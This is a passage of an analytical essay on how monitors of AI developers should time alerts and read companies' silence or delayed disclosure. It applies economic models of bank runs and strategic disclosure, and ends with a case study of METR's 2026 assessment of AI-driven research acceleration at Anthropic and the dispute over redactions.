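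Their simplest example has two players, such as two creditors of a bank. The bank's condition is bad, medium or good. A bad bank always fails, a good one always survives, and a medium one fails if either creditor withdraws. Each creditor can withdraw now, or wait and decide later. Withdrawing late from a bank that will fail costs c.

| Creditor's choice | Payoff if the bank can still survive | Payoff if it is doomed |
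|---|---|---|
| Withdraw now | 1 | 1 |
| Wait, then withdraw | 1 | 1 − c |
| Stay | 2 | 0 |

Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of being bad, a 70% chance of being medium and a 20% chance of being good. If both creditors stay, each gets 1.8 on average. But a creditor who expects the other to withdraw would get only 0.4 on average from staying, since only a good bank would survive, and so withdraws too. Both could still withdraw after an announcement at the start that the bank isn't bad, because the chance that it's good rises only to 22% and staying alone is worth only 0.44.

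Basak and Zhou's solution is an alert that goes off just before the second decision if the bank is bound to fail, either because the bank itself is weak or because the other creditor has already withdrawn. Their argument has three steps.

1. A creditor who waits will follow the alert. Withdrawing is clearly right if it sounds. A creditor who planned to withdraw even if it didn't sound would do better to withdraw now and avoid the possible cost of delay.
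2. If the alert doesn't sound, the bank survives. At that point it can still be saved, and by the first step nobody who waited will withdraw.
3. Waiting is therefore safe, and it is worthwhile if c is small enough. Even if the other creditor withdraws immediately, there is a 20% chance that the bank is good and waiting pays 2. In the other 80% of cases it pays 1 − c. With c at 0.1, the average is 1.12, which is better than the 1 from withdrawing now.

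Waiting and following the alert is then the only rationalizable strategy, the only one left after each creditor rules out strategies that are worse whatever a rational opponent does. Both creditors wait, so the alert sounds only if the bank is bad.

The first two steps hold no matter when the alert is due, but the third holds only if the wait is short. If c is 0.3, waiting pays only 0.96 in the worst case, and a creditor who fears a run may join the run. The limit on c in this example is 0.25, which is the chance that the bank is good divided by the chance that it is not.

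With many creditors and continuous time, c becomes a cost that grows with the wait. Suppose a shock will hit the bank at some point in the next 26 weeks, with every date equally likely. Creditors get 1 if they withdraw before the bank fails, 0.5 if they are too late, and 1.1 if they stay and the bank survives. If every creditor thinks the bank has at least a 20% chance of surviving whatever the others do, an alert within nine days prevents all panic. If that chance may be as low as 5%, the alert must come within two days.

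Basak and Zhou show that an alert reduces panic even when some creditors are almost certain that the bank isn't safe from a run, and that an earlier alert helps more. Their formula gives the following results for the same bank if each creditor has a noisy private estimate of the bank's strength.

| Alert due after | Share of creditors whose withdrawal the bank must be able to survive to avoid a panic |
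|---|---|
| No alert | 83% |
| 13 weeks | 71% |
| 4 weeks | 43% |
| 1 week | 16% |
| 1 day | 3% |

A quarterly alert is hardly better than none. Many creditors have already left by the time it is due, and if it correctly reports that the bank is doomed, their withdrawals may be the reason.

The alert can come much later when the disaster can happen only on a fixed date. Basak and Zhou's example is a country whose debt falls due in six months. Investors lose little by waiting because the country can't default before then. With Basak and Zhou's payoffs, a discount rate of 5% a year and the same 20% doubt, an alert on any day before the debt falls due would prevent panic.

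Basak and Zhou point to bank stress tests as real cases. American regulators announced their test procedures on 10 February 2009 and published the results on 7 May, and several studies describe that test as effective. Basak and Zhou also cite an argument that European tests worked less well because they came too late, though they describe the evidence as anecdotal. The American wait of 12 weeks was much longer than the limits in the bank example, and the reliability of those limits depends on the assumptions about costs and doubts.

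### What the alert has to contain

An alert can also come too early. If it announces whether the bank is bad before anyone can withdraw, panic remains possible, because creditors haven't had to give up anything to hear it. Creditors who choose to give something up to wait for the alert show that they mean to use the information. This is a small exception to the rule that earlier is better. Basak and Zhou note that a sender who cares about the creditors' welfare should schedule the alert as soon as possible after the start.

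The alert must also reflect what creditors have already done. If it covered only the bank's original condition, waiting would no longer be safe, because a creditor could hear nothing, stay, and lose everything after others had already left. Similarly, a monitor meant to calm a race between AI developers would have to report both whether AI was accelerating and how the developers were reacting.

One alert isn't enough if news keeps arriving from elsewhere, because creditors may act on the latest rumour after the alert has passed. Basak and Zhou show that a sender can still prevent panic by scheduling a new alert soon after each piece of outside news, as long as the news doesn't come too often. For AI, a monitor could promise a short assessment within days of any major model release or leak.

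A sender who only wants to prevent the disaster doesn't need to commit in advance, because it has no reason to misreport when the alert is due. A false alert is more dangerous, since it would make everyone withdraw and could bring down a sound bank.

### Restraint or joint action

To apply the model to AI, a monitor has to decide which action counts as the attack. The closest match is the earlier example of developers who each hold back only as long as they expect the others to. In that example, the attack is cutting safety testing, and the disaster is a race that nobody can stop. A monitor could tell developers not to cut testing for a week, and promise to report then whether the others had also held back.

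An alarm might not work here because waiting for it could do a developer too much harm. If AI research compounds, a developer that starts racing a week late may never catch up. Basak and Zhou's result fails when even a short delay is harmful, as it would be for creditors if a bank could collapse as soon as the first of them left.

The result also assumes that a disaster is equally bad whenever it comes. Once the alert sounds, everyone attacks at once. If a race between developers is inevitable, a monitor might prefer it to start next year, but an alert would start it immediately. Basak and Zhou accept that their policy is wrong for a sender who wants to postpone a disaster or keep the attack small.

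Often, though, a monitor wants joint action. Several governments might each be willing to restrict automated AI research, but only if the others do the same. The monitor then wants them to take the costly, irreversible step. Basak and Zhou say that their argument doesn't extend to this case, and that an alert can't persuade people to make an irreversible investment together. The alert works by making it attractive to wait, and governments that wait for one put off signing an agreement. A monitor that promised an alert could therefore delay the response it wanted, just as the earlier sender, by announcing a major report, delayed a minister who was ready to act.

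### When a promise can replace disclosure

*Informational Puts* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui, 2024) covers joint action as well as restraint. Players choose repeatedly between two actions, and each action becomes more attractive as more players take it. The sender prefers one of the two. Players can switch only at random moments, as governments do when they review a policy.

Suppose a group of governments has agreed to limit automated AI research, and a monitor wants them to stay in the agreement. The governments think there is a 60% chance that acceleration will last. If their estimate fell below 40%, each would leave even if it expected all the others to stay. If it were high enough, each would stay even if all the others left.

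The monitor says nothing as long as membership is on target. If too many governments leave, it runs a test that is very likely to make the remaining governments slightly more confident. For example, the test might have a 10-in-11 chance of raising their belief from 60% to 61% and a 1-in-11 chance of lowering it to 50%. The average is still 60%, as the averaging rule requires.

A single test that moves the belief by one point would not stop many departures, but the monitor can run another if governments keep leaving. When the belief is just below the level at which staying is best whatever the others do, one good result would raise it above that level. A government that is thinking of leaving therefore expects the others to come back, and stays. At a slightly lower belief, governments can foresee that one good result would bring them to the point where everyone stays, so they stay too. The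 same reasoning applies at each lower belief down to the 40% limit, so everyone stays and the monitor never has to run a test. Koh and colleagues compare this to the "Fed put", the belief that America's central bank will step in if markets fall, which can keep investors from selling.

The promise is credible because even the bad result leaves the belief at 50%, where the same method still works. A test that could rule out lasting acceleration entirely would also deter governments from leaving if they believed the monitor would run it. But the monitor would be reluctant to run it when the time came, because a bad result would end the agreement permanently.

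Silence isn't enough when governments are too sceptical. At a belief of 20%, they would leave even if they expected everyone else to stay. The monitor must then disclose precise evidence immediately, which either lifts the belief just above 40% or reduces it to zero. By the averaging rule, this can succeed at most half the time. If the monitor waits and some governments leave, the belief needed to keep the rest rises. Once it reaches 50%, the chance of success is only 40%. Koh and colleagues find that releasing the evidence gradually is worse than releasing it at once, for the same reason.

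So even in a theory that favours silence, a monitor can stay quiet only if its audience already believes enough to act together and the monitor can produce new evidence quickly. The method would fail if all the governments could leave on the same morning, because no test would come in time. Koh and colleagues also acknowledge that their result relies on strong assumptions about how far ahead people reason.

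A sender can use this method for any aim. For example, a developer could use the same promise to hold together a group that had agreed not to regulate. Governments should therefore ask what evidence a quiet monitor has, even when cooperation is going well.

### Do warnings cause panic?

In these models, panic is a rational response to what others might do. Officials who withhold a warning usually fear instead that the public will panic irrationally. Disaster researchers have studied that fear since the 1950s and mostly found it misplaced.

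The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli argued in *The Nature and Conditions of Panic* (1954) that panic flight needs unusual conditions, such as people believing that they may soon be trapped. In a 1990 review of research on emergency warnings, Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen listed public panic among the myths that discourage officials from issuing warnings. More often, people respond too slowly because they look for confirmation, call relatives and watch what their neighbours do before they act. A monitor with little slack therefore has reason to warn earlier, because people will spend part of the lead time checking.

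In *Elites and Panic* (2008), Lee Clarke and Caron Chess describe three ways in which panic can involve people in power: officials may fear it in the public, cause it, or panic themselves. New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 is a well-known example of officials panicking. Amid reports of widespread violence, many of which later proved false or exaggerated, the mayor ordered about 1,500 police officers to leave search and rescue and deal with looting. Clarke and Chess classify examples but don't measure how often officials panic. Their argument still matters for AI because the first readers of a monitor's report are likely to be officials and executives. Briefing them confidentially keeps the public calm but doesn't stop them from making hasty decisions themselves.

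There is evidence on the other side, though little of it involves panic. In 1979, two days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. His advice applied to a few thousand people, but about 144,000 left the area. They had heard conflicting accounts of the danger, and leaving for a few days was a reasonable precaution. In 2005, less than a month after Katrina, more than two million people fled Hurricane Rita in Texas. Roads jammed for many hours in extreme heat, and around 100 people died in the evacuation, including 23 in a bus fire. A warning can therefore do serious harm when too many people follow it at once, even if each person acts sensibly.

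Financial runs are stronger counter-evidence. On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on the sale of securities and a plan to raise new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March. The bank had large unrealised losses, so it is hard to tell how much of the run was panic and how much was a response to real weakness. But the announcement clearly set off the run, and customers who withdrew their money first had good reason to.

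Most disaster research concerns physical dangers, where one person's escape usually doesn't make the danger worse for others. It is a fair guide to how the public would react to a report on AI acceleration, which few people could do much about quickly anyway. The research applies poorly to rival developers and investors, who, like the bank's customers, may gain by moving before everyone else. Withholding the report is also risky with this group, because a leak would reach some of them before others and leave the rest guessing who had already moved. A monitor that fears a race would do better to publish the evidence and commit to reporting, on a set date a few days later, how the other developers have responded.

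## Reading silence and dating evidence that a developer controls

To report how other developers have responded to an alarm, a monitor needs records that only those developers hold, and each developer will be more willing to hand over some records than others. Economists call evidence "good" if it moves the receiver's belief in the direction the sender wants, and "bad" if it moves the belief the other way. The labels describe the sender's interests, not safety, so proof of acceleration is bad evidence for a developer that wants regulators to hold off and good evidence for one that wants investors to expect rapid growth.

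### Why silence should give a developer away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) are two sources of a result economists call unraveling, in which a company that can prove what it knows ends up disclosing everything. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 show their grades, an employer will assume that the rest average 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then gains by disclosing too, which lowers the average of the silent students to 2.45. This continues until only the worst students have nothing to gain by disclosing.

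In Milgrom's example, a salesman can hide facts about a product but can't misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that the salesman would withhold something only if it were very unfavourable. The salesman can then do no better than disclose everything.

Milgrom's result requires disclosure to cost nothing and the buyer to notice any withholding. Either condition may fail for AI developers. Publishing records of how a company divides its computing power has a cost, because the records can help its competitors. Suppose that results are spread evenly from 0 to 1, where 1 is best for the developer, and that publishing costs 0.1 on the same scale. By the formula in Smith's lecture, the developer then withholds any result below 0.2, even if everyone knows that it has a result.

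Outsiders also may not know whether the evidence exists. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would affect the share price but not the company's future earnings. Dye's explanation is that some managers have no information and can't prove it, so outsiders can't distinguish them from managers who are withholding bad news. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed the same idea in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*.

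### What silence implies

The minister in the earlier example thinks there is a 20% chance of acceleration at a developer and acts if that probability rises above 30%. The developer may or may not have conclusive evidence. It wants to avoid regulation, so it publishes proof that there is no acceleration and hides proof that there is.

Imagine 100 such developers, with acceleration at 20 of them. If half of all developers have evidence, 40 of the 80 without acceleration publish reassuring results and the other 40 have nothing to publish. All 20 with acceleration stay silent. The minister therefore hears nothing from 60 developers, and acceleration is real at 20 of them, or 33%. If q is the chance that a developer has evidence, the belief after silence is

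0.2 ÷ [0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − q)]

| Chance the developer has evidence | Minister's belief after silence | Chance the developer is hiding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 25% | 25% | 6% |
| 50% | 33% | 17% |
| 75% | 50% | 38% |
| 90% | 71% | 64% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Silence alone makes the minister act once q exceeds about 42%. If the developer has a 10% chance of obtaining evidence each month, q passes that threshold in the sixth month. *Damages and Materiality* (Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, 2024) describes the same effect in financial markets, where investors value a company less the longer it says nothing between compulsory reports. However, *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) finds that silence can be a good sign where courts punish concealment.

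Even a small doubt about whether evidence exists can let a developer hide many bad results. Suppose again that results are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that publishing is free. If there is a 10% chance that the developer has no result to publish, Smith's formula implies that it can hide the worst 24% of results. With a 1% chance, it can still hide the worst 9%. A monitor therefore gains a lot by establishing for certain that a developer ran a test, even if the monitor never sees the score.

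Smith notes that managers at real companies disclose bad news more often than these models can explain, perhaps to build a reputation for candour or to avoid lawsuits. A monitor that treats every silence as an admission will therefore sometimes be wrong.

Libgober, Michaeli and Wiedman (2023), in *With a Grain of Salt*, study investors who hear a rumour about a company that stays silent. In the minister's case, the rumour could be an anonymous post claiming that a developer's research has accelerated, when the developer has a 50% chance of having evidence. Suppose half of anonymous posts are accurate and the rest are noise, which points to acceleration 20% of the time regardless of the truth. If the minister knew that the developer had no evidence, the post would raise the minister's estimate of the chance of acceleration from 20% to 60%. Because the developer might have denied the claim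 and didn't, the estimate rises to 75%, and the chance that the post is accurate rises from 50% to about 63%.

If a developer stays silent about a post claiming that nothing has changed, the post becomes less credible, with a 45% chance of being accurate, because a developer that knew it to be true would have confirmed it. Libgober and colleagues show that a more favourable rumour can lower a silent company's share price. A monitor should therefore ask the developer to respond to a leak before deciding how much weight to give the leak.

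### Waiting for someone else's news

A developer with mildly good evidence may hold it back to see what others publish. In *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011) model a company that can disclose before or after public news about its market. Acharya describes the choice as a real option because the company can't take a disclosure back.

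Suppose a developer has a study that would settle the minister's belief at 18%, below the current 20%. An outside report due next month is equally likely to lower the current belief to 10% or raise it to 30%. If the developer publishes now, the belief stays at 18%. If it waits, it can publish the study only if the report is alarming. The belief then ends up at 10% or 18%, an average of 14%. By waiting, the developer gives up a two-point reduction for a month in return for a belief that is on average four points lower afterwards than if it had published now.

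Companies in this position may all go quiet before the outside news arrives. If the news is bad, many disclose at once, while good news slows disclosure. Announcements therefore cluster in bad times even though the companies received their information at different times.

For AI, the outside news may be the monitor's own report. A monitor that announces a publication date gives developers a reason to hold back their evidence until they have read the report, so the monitor should collect their records well before that date. If several developers answer an alarming report with reassuring studies within days, they probably had them already. Jung and Kwon drew the same inference about managers who respond to bad news by showing that things are not as bad as investors feared.

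Late disclosure alone doesn't prove bad faith. *Not Only What but Also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2014) models a manager who may learn two facts about a company at different times. In the model, if the manager discloses only one fact, investors value the company more highly when the disclosure comes late.

A small example shows how this works. Seven developers have each published a benchmark score, and investors don't know whether any of them also has a staff survey. Five have no survey, and would score 50 on average if they ran one. Two are hiding surveys with scores of 40 and 10, where higher is better for the developer. The average across all seven is about 43, which is higher than either hidden score, so both developers have reason to hide their surveys.

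Now suppose the benchmark score came out late. A developer that had the survey score of 40 but not yet the benchmark score would have published the survey earlier, because that was better than saying nothing. Investors can therefore rule out that case. Removing a score below the average raises the average, here from 42.9 to 43.3. Guttman and colleagues prove that investors read the later disclosure more favourably in every equilibrium of their model.

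### What a timestamp changes

In that model the company's value doesn't change, so old evidence is as useful as new, but evidence of acceleration goes out of date. Kolb and Zhou (2026), in *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps*, study a hidden state that switches randomly between good and bad. At a random date the sender obtains one piece of conclusive evidence about the state on that date, and can disclose it then, later or never. The sender wants the receiver's belief in the good state to be as high as possible for as long as possible, and can't commit to a disclosure policy in advance.

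They compare settings with and without a timestamp, a verifiable date showing when the evidence was created. Without one, the receiver has to guess how old the evidence is. Medical test results and audit reports usually have reliable dates. Sales figures may not, since sales staff sometimes delay closing a deal that is ready so that it counts towards the next period.

#### Evidence with dates

When evidence is timestamped, the sender discloses good evidence immediately. If a developer waits until June to show investors that its research was accelerating in March, the investors end up with the same belief as if they had seen the evidence in March, but the developer's share price has been lower for those three months.

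The sender keeps bad evidence until it is old enough to do no harm. Suppose a developer wants regulators to believe that there is no acceleration, and their response grows with their belief that there is. Acceleration starts and stops at a rate of 5% a month, so with no other information regulators think it is 50% likely. Fresh proof would raise their belief to 100%, but proof that is a months old raises it only to

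50% + 50% × e^(−0.1a)

Silence makes regulators more worried, because a developer with good evidence would have published it. The developer discloses its bad evidence once the belief that disclosure would give regulators has fallen to the level that silence produces. Kolb and Zhou's equations give the following delays.

| Average time until the developer obtains evidence | Delay before it discloses bad evidence | Regulators' belief in acceleration at that point |
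|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 12.8 months | 64% |
| 5 months | 8.8 months | 71% |
| 2 months | 5.0 months | 80% |

The delay in this example is the same for evidence of every date because regulators start from the long-run average of 50%. If they started out more worried than that, the delay would be longer for later evidence, and if they started out less worried, it would be shorter.

A timestamp therefore gets the bad evidence published, but perhaps a year late. If the response window is short, evidence that late is of little use except as a historical record. The table also suggests that requiring frequent tests shortens the delay, because a developer can't use silence to conceal bad evidence for long when regulators expect it to have evidence soon.

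If the bad state is permanent, the sender never discloses bad evidence, with or without a timestamp. In that case, proof that acceleration began last year also proves that it is happening today. Many people who worry about an intelligence explosion expect acceleration to be permanent. If they are right, a developer that fears regulation won't volunteer its evidence even when it can be dated, and a monitor will need direct access to the developer's records.

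#### Good evidence without dates

Without timestamps, a sender can pass off old good evidence as new. If investors treat any proof of acceleration as fresh, a developer that waits a little before publishing will have a lower share price during the wait but a higher one afterwards, because the proof seems more recent than it is.

Kolb and Zhou calculate when this is worthwhile. If p is the investors' current belief in acceleration, a short wait costs 1 − p per unit of time. The gain is

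λ₁ ÷ (λ₀ + λ₁ + r)

where λ₁ is the rate at which acceleration ends, λ₀ is the rate at which it starts again and r is the developer's discount rate. If acceleration ends at 5% a month, never restarts, and the developer discounts the future at 5% a month, the gain is 0.05 ÷ 0.10, or 0.5. The developer should wait if investors already think acceleration is more than 50% likely. A developer that has already convinced most investors can therefore gain the most by saving its evidence for later.

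Investors anticipate this, so they stop treating undated evidence as fresh. When acceleration can't restart, Kolb and Zhou find an equilibrium with up to three phases. In the "stockpiling" phase, while investors are very confident (above 75% in this example), developers publish nothing and evidence builds up. In the "purging" phase, developers release the stockpile at random times, at a rate that eventually rises. Once the stockpile is empty, they publish any new evidence immediately. If investors' confidence starts at 50% or below, developers publish immediately from the beginning.

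The stockpiled evidence can't all come out at once, because investors would know that much of it was old and discount all of it. A developer could then do better by waiting a moment longer and appearing to have something new. In the model, each developer has only one piece of evidence, so a monitor would see this staggered release only by comparing many developers.

#### Bad evidence without dates

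Without a timestamp, a sender can't prove that bad evidence is old. Disclosing it always lowers the receiver's belief in the good state at first, but the receiver later stops treating the absence of good evidence as a bad sign. An impatient sender cares little about that later benefit. Kolb and Zhou show that, for any length of time, a sufficiently impatient sender will withhold undated bad evidence for longer.

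Whether and when the developer then discloses depends on how old regulators assume the evidence is. If regulators treat any undated proof of acceleration as new, an impatient developer may never disclose it. If they instead average over all the dates on which it could have arisen, there is an equilibrium in which developers disclose bad evidence in bursts at regular intervals. The evidence ages between bursts, which makes it less damaging to the developer. Continuous disclosure wouldn't work, because regulators would know that each item was new.

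These bursts look much like a reporting schedule. A developer that publishes all its unwelcome findings every six months may be meeting a commitment to openness, or it may have chosen the interval that harms it least.

### Investors and regulators at the same time

The same evidence of acceleration gets different treatment depending on whom the developer is trying to influence.

| | Courting investors (acceleration is good) | Facing regulators (acceleration is bad) |
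|---|---|---|
| Evidence with verifiable dates | Published immediately | Published after a delay, or never if acceleration can't end |
| Evidence without dates | May build up if investors are already confident, then comes out gradually | Long delays, then bursts, or never published |

Most large developers have both investors and regulators as audiences, and anything they publish reaches both. A developer's incentive to disclose may depend on timing. It has more reason to show how much research its AI does when it is about to raise money, and more reason to keep quiet just before a vote on regulation. A monitor can compare what the developer tells the two groups. If it tells investors that AI has transformed its research and tells regulators that it has no reliable measurements, at least one of those accounts needs explaining.

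Competitors' reactions also affect what a developer discloses. According to Smith's lecture, a company gains twice from news that makes rivals cut back, but is hurt by good news to the extent that it encourages them to expand. A result showing that one developer has pulled far ahead might discourage rivals, while one showing that a method of automating research works might lead them all to pursue it. The developer may therefore keep the method's success quiet even while courting investors.

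Kolb and Zhou's model has only one audience, and the sender's payoff rises in proportion to that audience's belief. This describes a share price fairly well but fits a minister with a fixed threshold less well, because the developer then mainly wants to keep the minister's belief below 30%. In the model, the sender also has no other private information and obtains evidence only once, while a real developer tests its AI models constantly. Kolb and Zhou show that the sender still has an incentive to delay undated good evidence when more evidence can arrive, at least if the bad state is permanent. They only conjecture that the sender would still release dated good evidence immediately.

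### Checks on dated evidence

A monitor should settle the rules for dating tests before anyone knows the results. By the averaging rule, the sender in Kolb and Zhou's model has the same expected payoff under any disclosure strategy that the receiver understands. A developer that doesn't yet know what its tests will show therefore loses nothing on average by agreeing to date them, but it may have a strong reason to object once it has a bad result.

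The monitor should ask when the developer created the underlying data, since the date on a report may be months later. A developer could claim that evidence is older or newer than it is, and the monitor needs a different proof for each case. To show that a file is at least a certain age, the developer can give the monitor a cryptographic hash of the file on the day it creates the file. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file but reveals nothing about its contents. The hash doesn't prove that the file is new, because a developer could hash an old file today. To check that a test is recent, the monitor can supply new questions and confirm that the results include answers to them.

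A new benchmark score can describe a model that has already been in use for months. Suppose a developer starts using a model internally in January, then releases it and publishes its score in June. By then the capability is at least five months old, and the model may have been speeding up research all that time. If a monitor plots the model at June, any bend in the trend will appear five months late. The monitor should therefore record when each model came into internal use and how widely staff used it, as well as when it was released to the public.

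When the developer doesn't hand over evidence, the monitor should record what it asked for, when it asked, and what the developer answered. "We have no such test" and "we have it but won't share it" mean different things. In the minister's example, with a 50% chance that evidence exists, silence raises the belief from 20% to 33%. If the monitor can confirm that the developer never ran the test, the belief returns to 20%. The monitor shouldn't take the developer's word for this, because a developer with a bad result would want to give the same answer. Computing logs can often show whether a test took place.

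A refusal may have an innocent explanation, such as the commercial sensitivity that Anthropic gave for its redactions. Suppose a developer definitely has the result, always refuses to share it if it shows acceleration, and refuses 30% of the time for commercial reasons if it doesn't. The minister's belief after a refusal should then be

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 45%

The more often developers refuse for ordinary commercial reasons, the less a refusal reveals. A log of past refusals helps the monitor estimate how often that happens, especially if some of the withheld material later becomes public.

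The monitor then has to publish the gaps along with the findings. It can list each missing item, the date of the request and the developer's reason for withholding it without revealing anything confidential. If the monitor leaves out the refusal, the minister may assume that nobody asked, keep the belief at 20% and do nothing, even though the minister would act at 45%.

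## How evidence of acceleration reached the public in 2026

When METR released its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026, it told readers that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and it included a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. The assessment followed nine months of company reports, outside reviews and statements to investors, and their dates show roughly how long each step took.

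| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Anthropic reports a very low risk from automated research |
| 8 May | METR publishes its review of that report |
| June | Anthropic says its engineers ship eight times as much code as before |
| 15 July | Anthropic has the models that METR later judges may have crossed a warning threshold |
| 12 August | METR's access to Anthropic's internal data begins |
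| By 14 August | Anthropic publishes its second risk report of the year |
| 29 October | METR's access ends |
| 2 November | Anthropic tells investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment |
| 10 November | Anthropic says that it has met the threshold, based on expected progress |

### Two risk reports

In February Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed in May, based on its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. It did not rely on Anthropic's evidence, because the staff survey had the weaknesses described earlier and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The lack of public reports is informative because many outsiders can use Opus 4.6, so it would be of little help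 in judging an unreleased model.

METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. The threshold that took effect in July, described earlier, covers this case.

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. Kwa (2026) tried to convert this into research output. If each line of code was as good and as concise as before, every standard economic model Kwa tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagreed. Even if Kwa was right, Anthropic's models weren't necessarily improving twice as fast, because research also depends on computing power for experiments.

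Anthropic's second report was public by 14 August, when SiliconANGLE published *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In the report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. Privately, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speed-up just below 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

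The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold. A reader who thinks any speed-up factor between 1 and 3 is equally likely, and then hears that the figure is below 2, will expect 1.5 on average and rule out a doubling. A reader who saw the private wording would expect a figure near 2 and put the chance of a doubling somewhat below one half. A minister who acts when the chance of a doubling reaches 30% might therefore act on the private wording but not on the public one.

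In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, METR agreed that the 15 July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

### How METR reached its estimate

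METR's team at Anthropic was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team worked from internal records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself. METR dated each of those models by when most employees could start using it, which avoids the dating error that release dates cause.

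| Quantity | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment of the change in pace | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it |
| Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% interval) |
| The same growth under other analysis choices | None preferred | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | About 80% | Substantially uncertain |

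The comparison period for the overall judgment runs from March 2024 to October 2025. The benchmark scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. The 95% interval covers the uncertainty in each model's score, but not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumed spread of task difficulty. METR said most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 is therefore a better guide to what the public benchmark evidence can establish.

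METR also based its overall judgment partly on evidence it couldn't publish, and not everyone on the team agreed with that judgment. Scores from unreleased models were evidence against a single jump, but Anthropic may have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger than it was.

The 80% figure is a subjective estimate. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus. According to Brinsa, one researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the largest factor.

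If the pace of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI added progress worth 0.8 times the old pace. If the pace rose to only 1.3 times the old one, the same share would be worth 0.24 times the old pace. Much of the policy argument therefore depends on two uncertain numbers, the size of the increase and AI's share of it. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the second.

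The findings also apply mainly to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might do so soon.

METR disclosed several limits on its independence. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and midway through the process it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

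### Where the 113 days went

The period from 15 July to 5 November lasted 113 days, or about 16 weeks. At double the old pace, it contained as much progress as about 32 weeks did before.

| Period | Days | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July to 12 August | 28 | Anthropic worked on its own report |
| 12 August to 29 October | 78 | METR gathered and analysed evidence |
| 29 October to 5 November | 7 | METR completed and published its assessment |

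The last two stages probably overlapped. METR may have drafted parts of the assessment in October, and Anthropic may have started reviewing them then. But the assessment was published only a week after METR's access ended, so the company's review probably affected readers far more by withholding evidence than by delaying publication.

Anthropic had its own estimate within about 30 days, and the other 83 days went into an outside check. Part of that time was unavoidable, since METR had to understand unfamiliar data and interview busy people. But a review with less access isn't necessarily faster. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined another part of the August report for METR. The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version, but it still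 came out on 20 October, at least 67 days after the public report.

METR's staff were also busy with other work. METR's *Updates* lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, testimony to the US Senate and a test of OpenAI's monitoring systems, all in September and October. METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, so a lack of qualified staff seems a more likely cause of delay than a lack of money.

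The acceleration began well before 15 July. METR found that Anthropic's scores had grown faster from October 2025, about 13 months before METR published. Nobody could have distinguished a lasting change from one model that happened to score well in the first few weeks, but the 113 days cover only the final part of the delay.

### The dispute over redaction

Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the missing details had commercial value and might help rivals speed up.

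This argument is stronger for some of the withheld items than for others. Anthropic withheld intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A rival that knew what limits Anthropic's research could learn where extra spending would help. An estimate of how fast Anthropic's algorithms are improving would reveal less about how to improve them, although it would help rivals judge how far behind they are.

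The headline finding could also accelerate other developers, because one that learns a competitor has roughly doubled its pace, mostly with AI, has a strong reason to automate its own research. Anthropic allowed METR to publish that finding. The company was also preparing to sell shares, and commercial secrecy would have justified many of the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell which motive explains a particular redaction.

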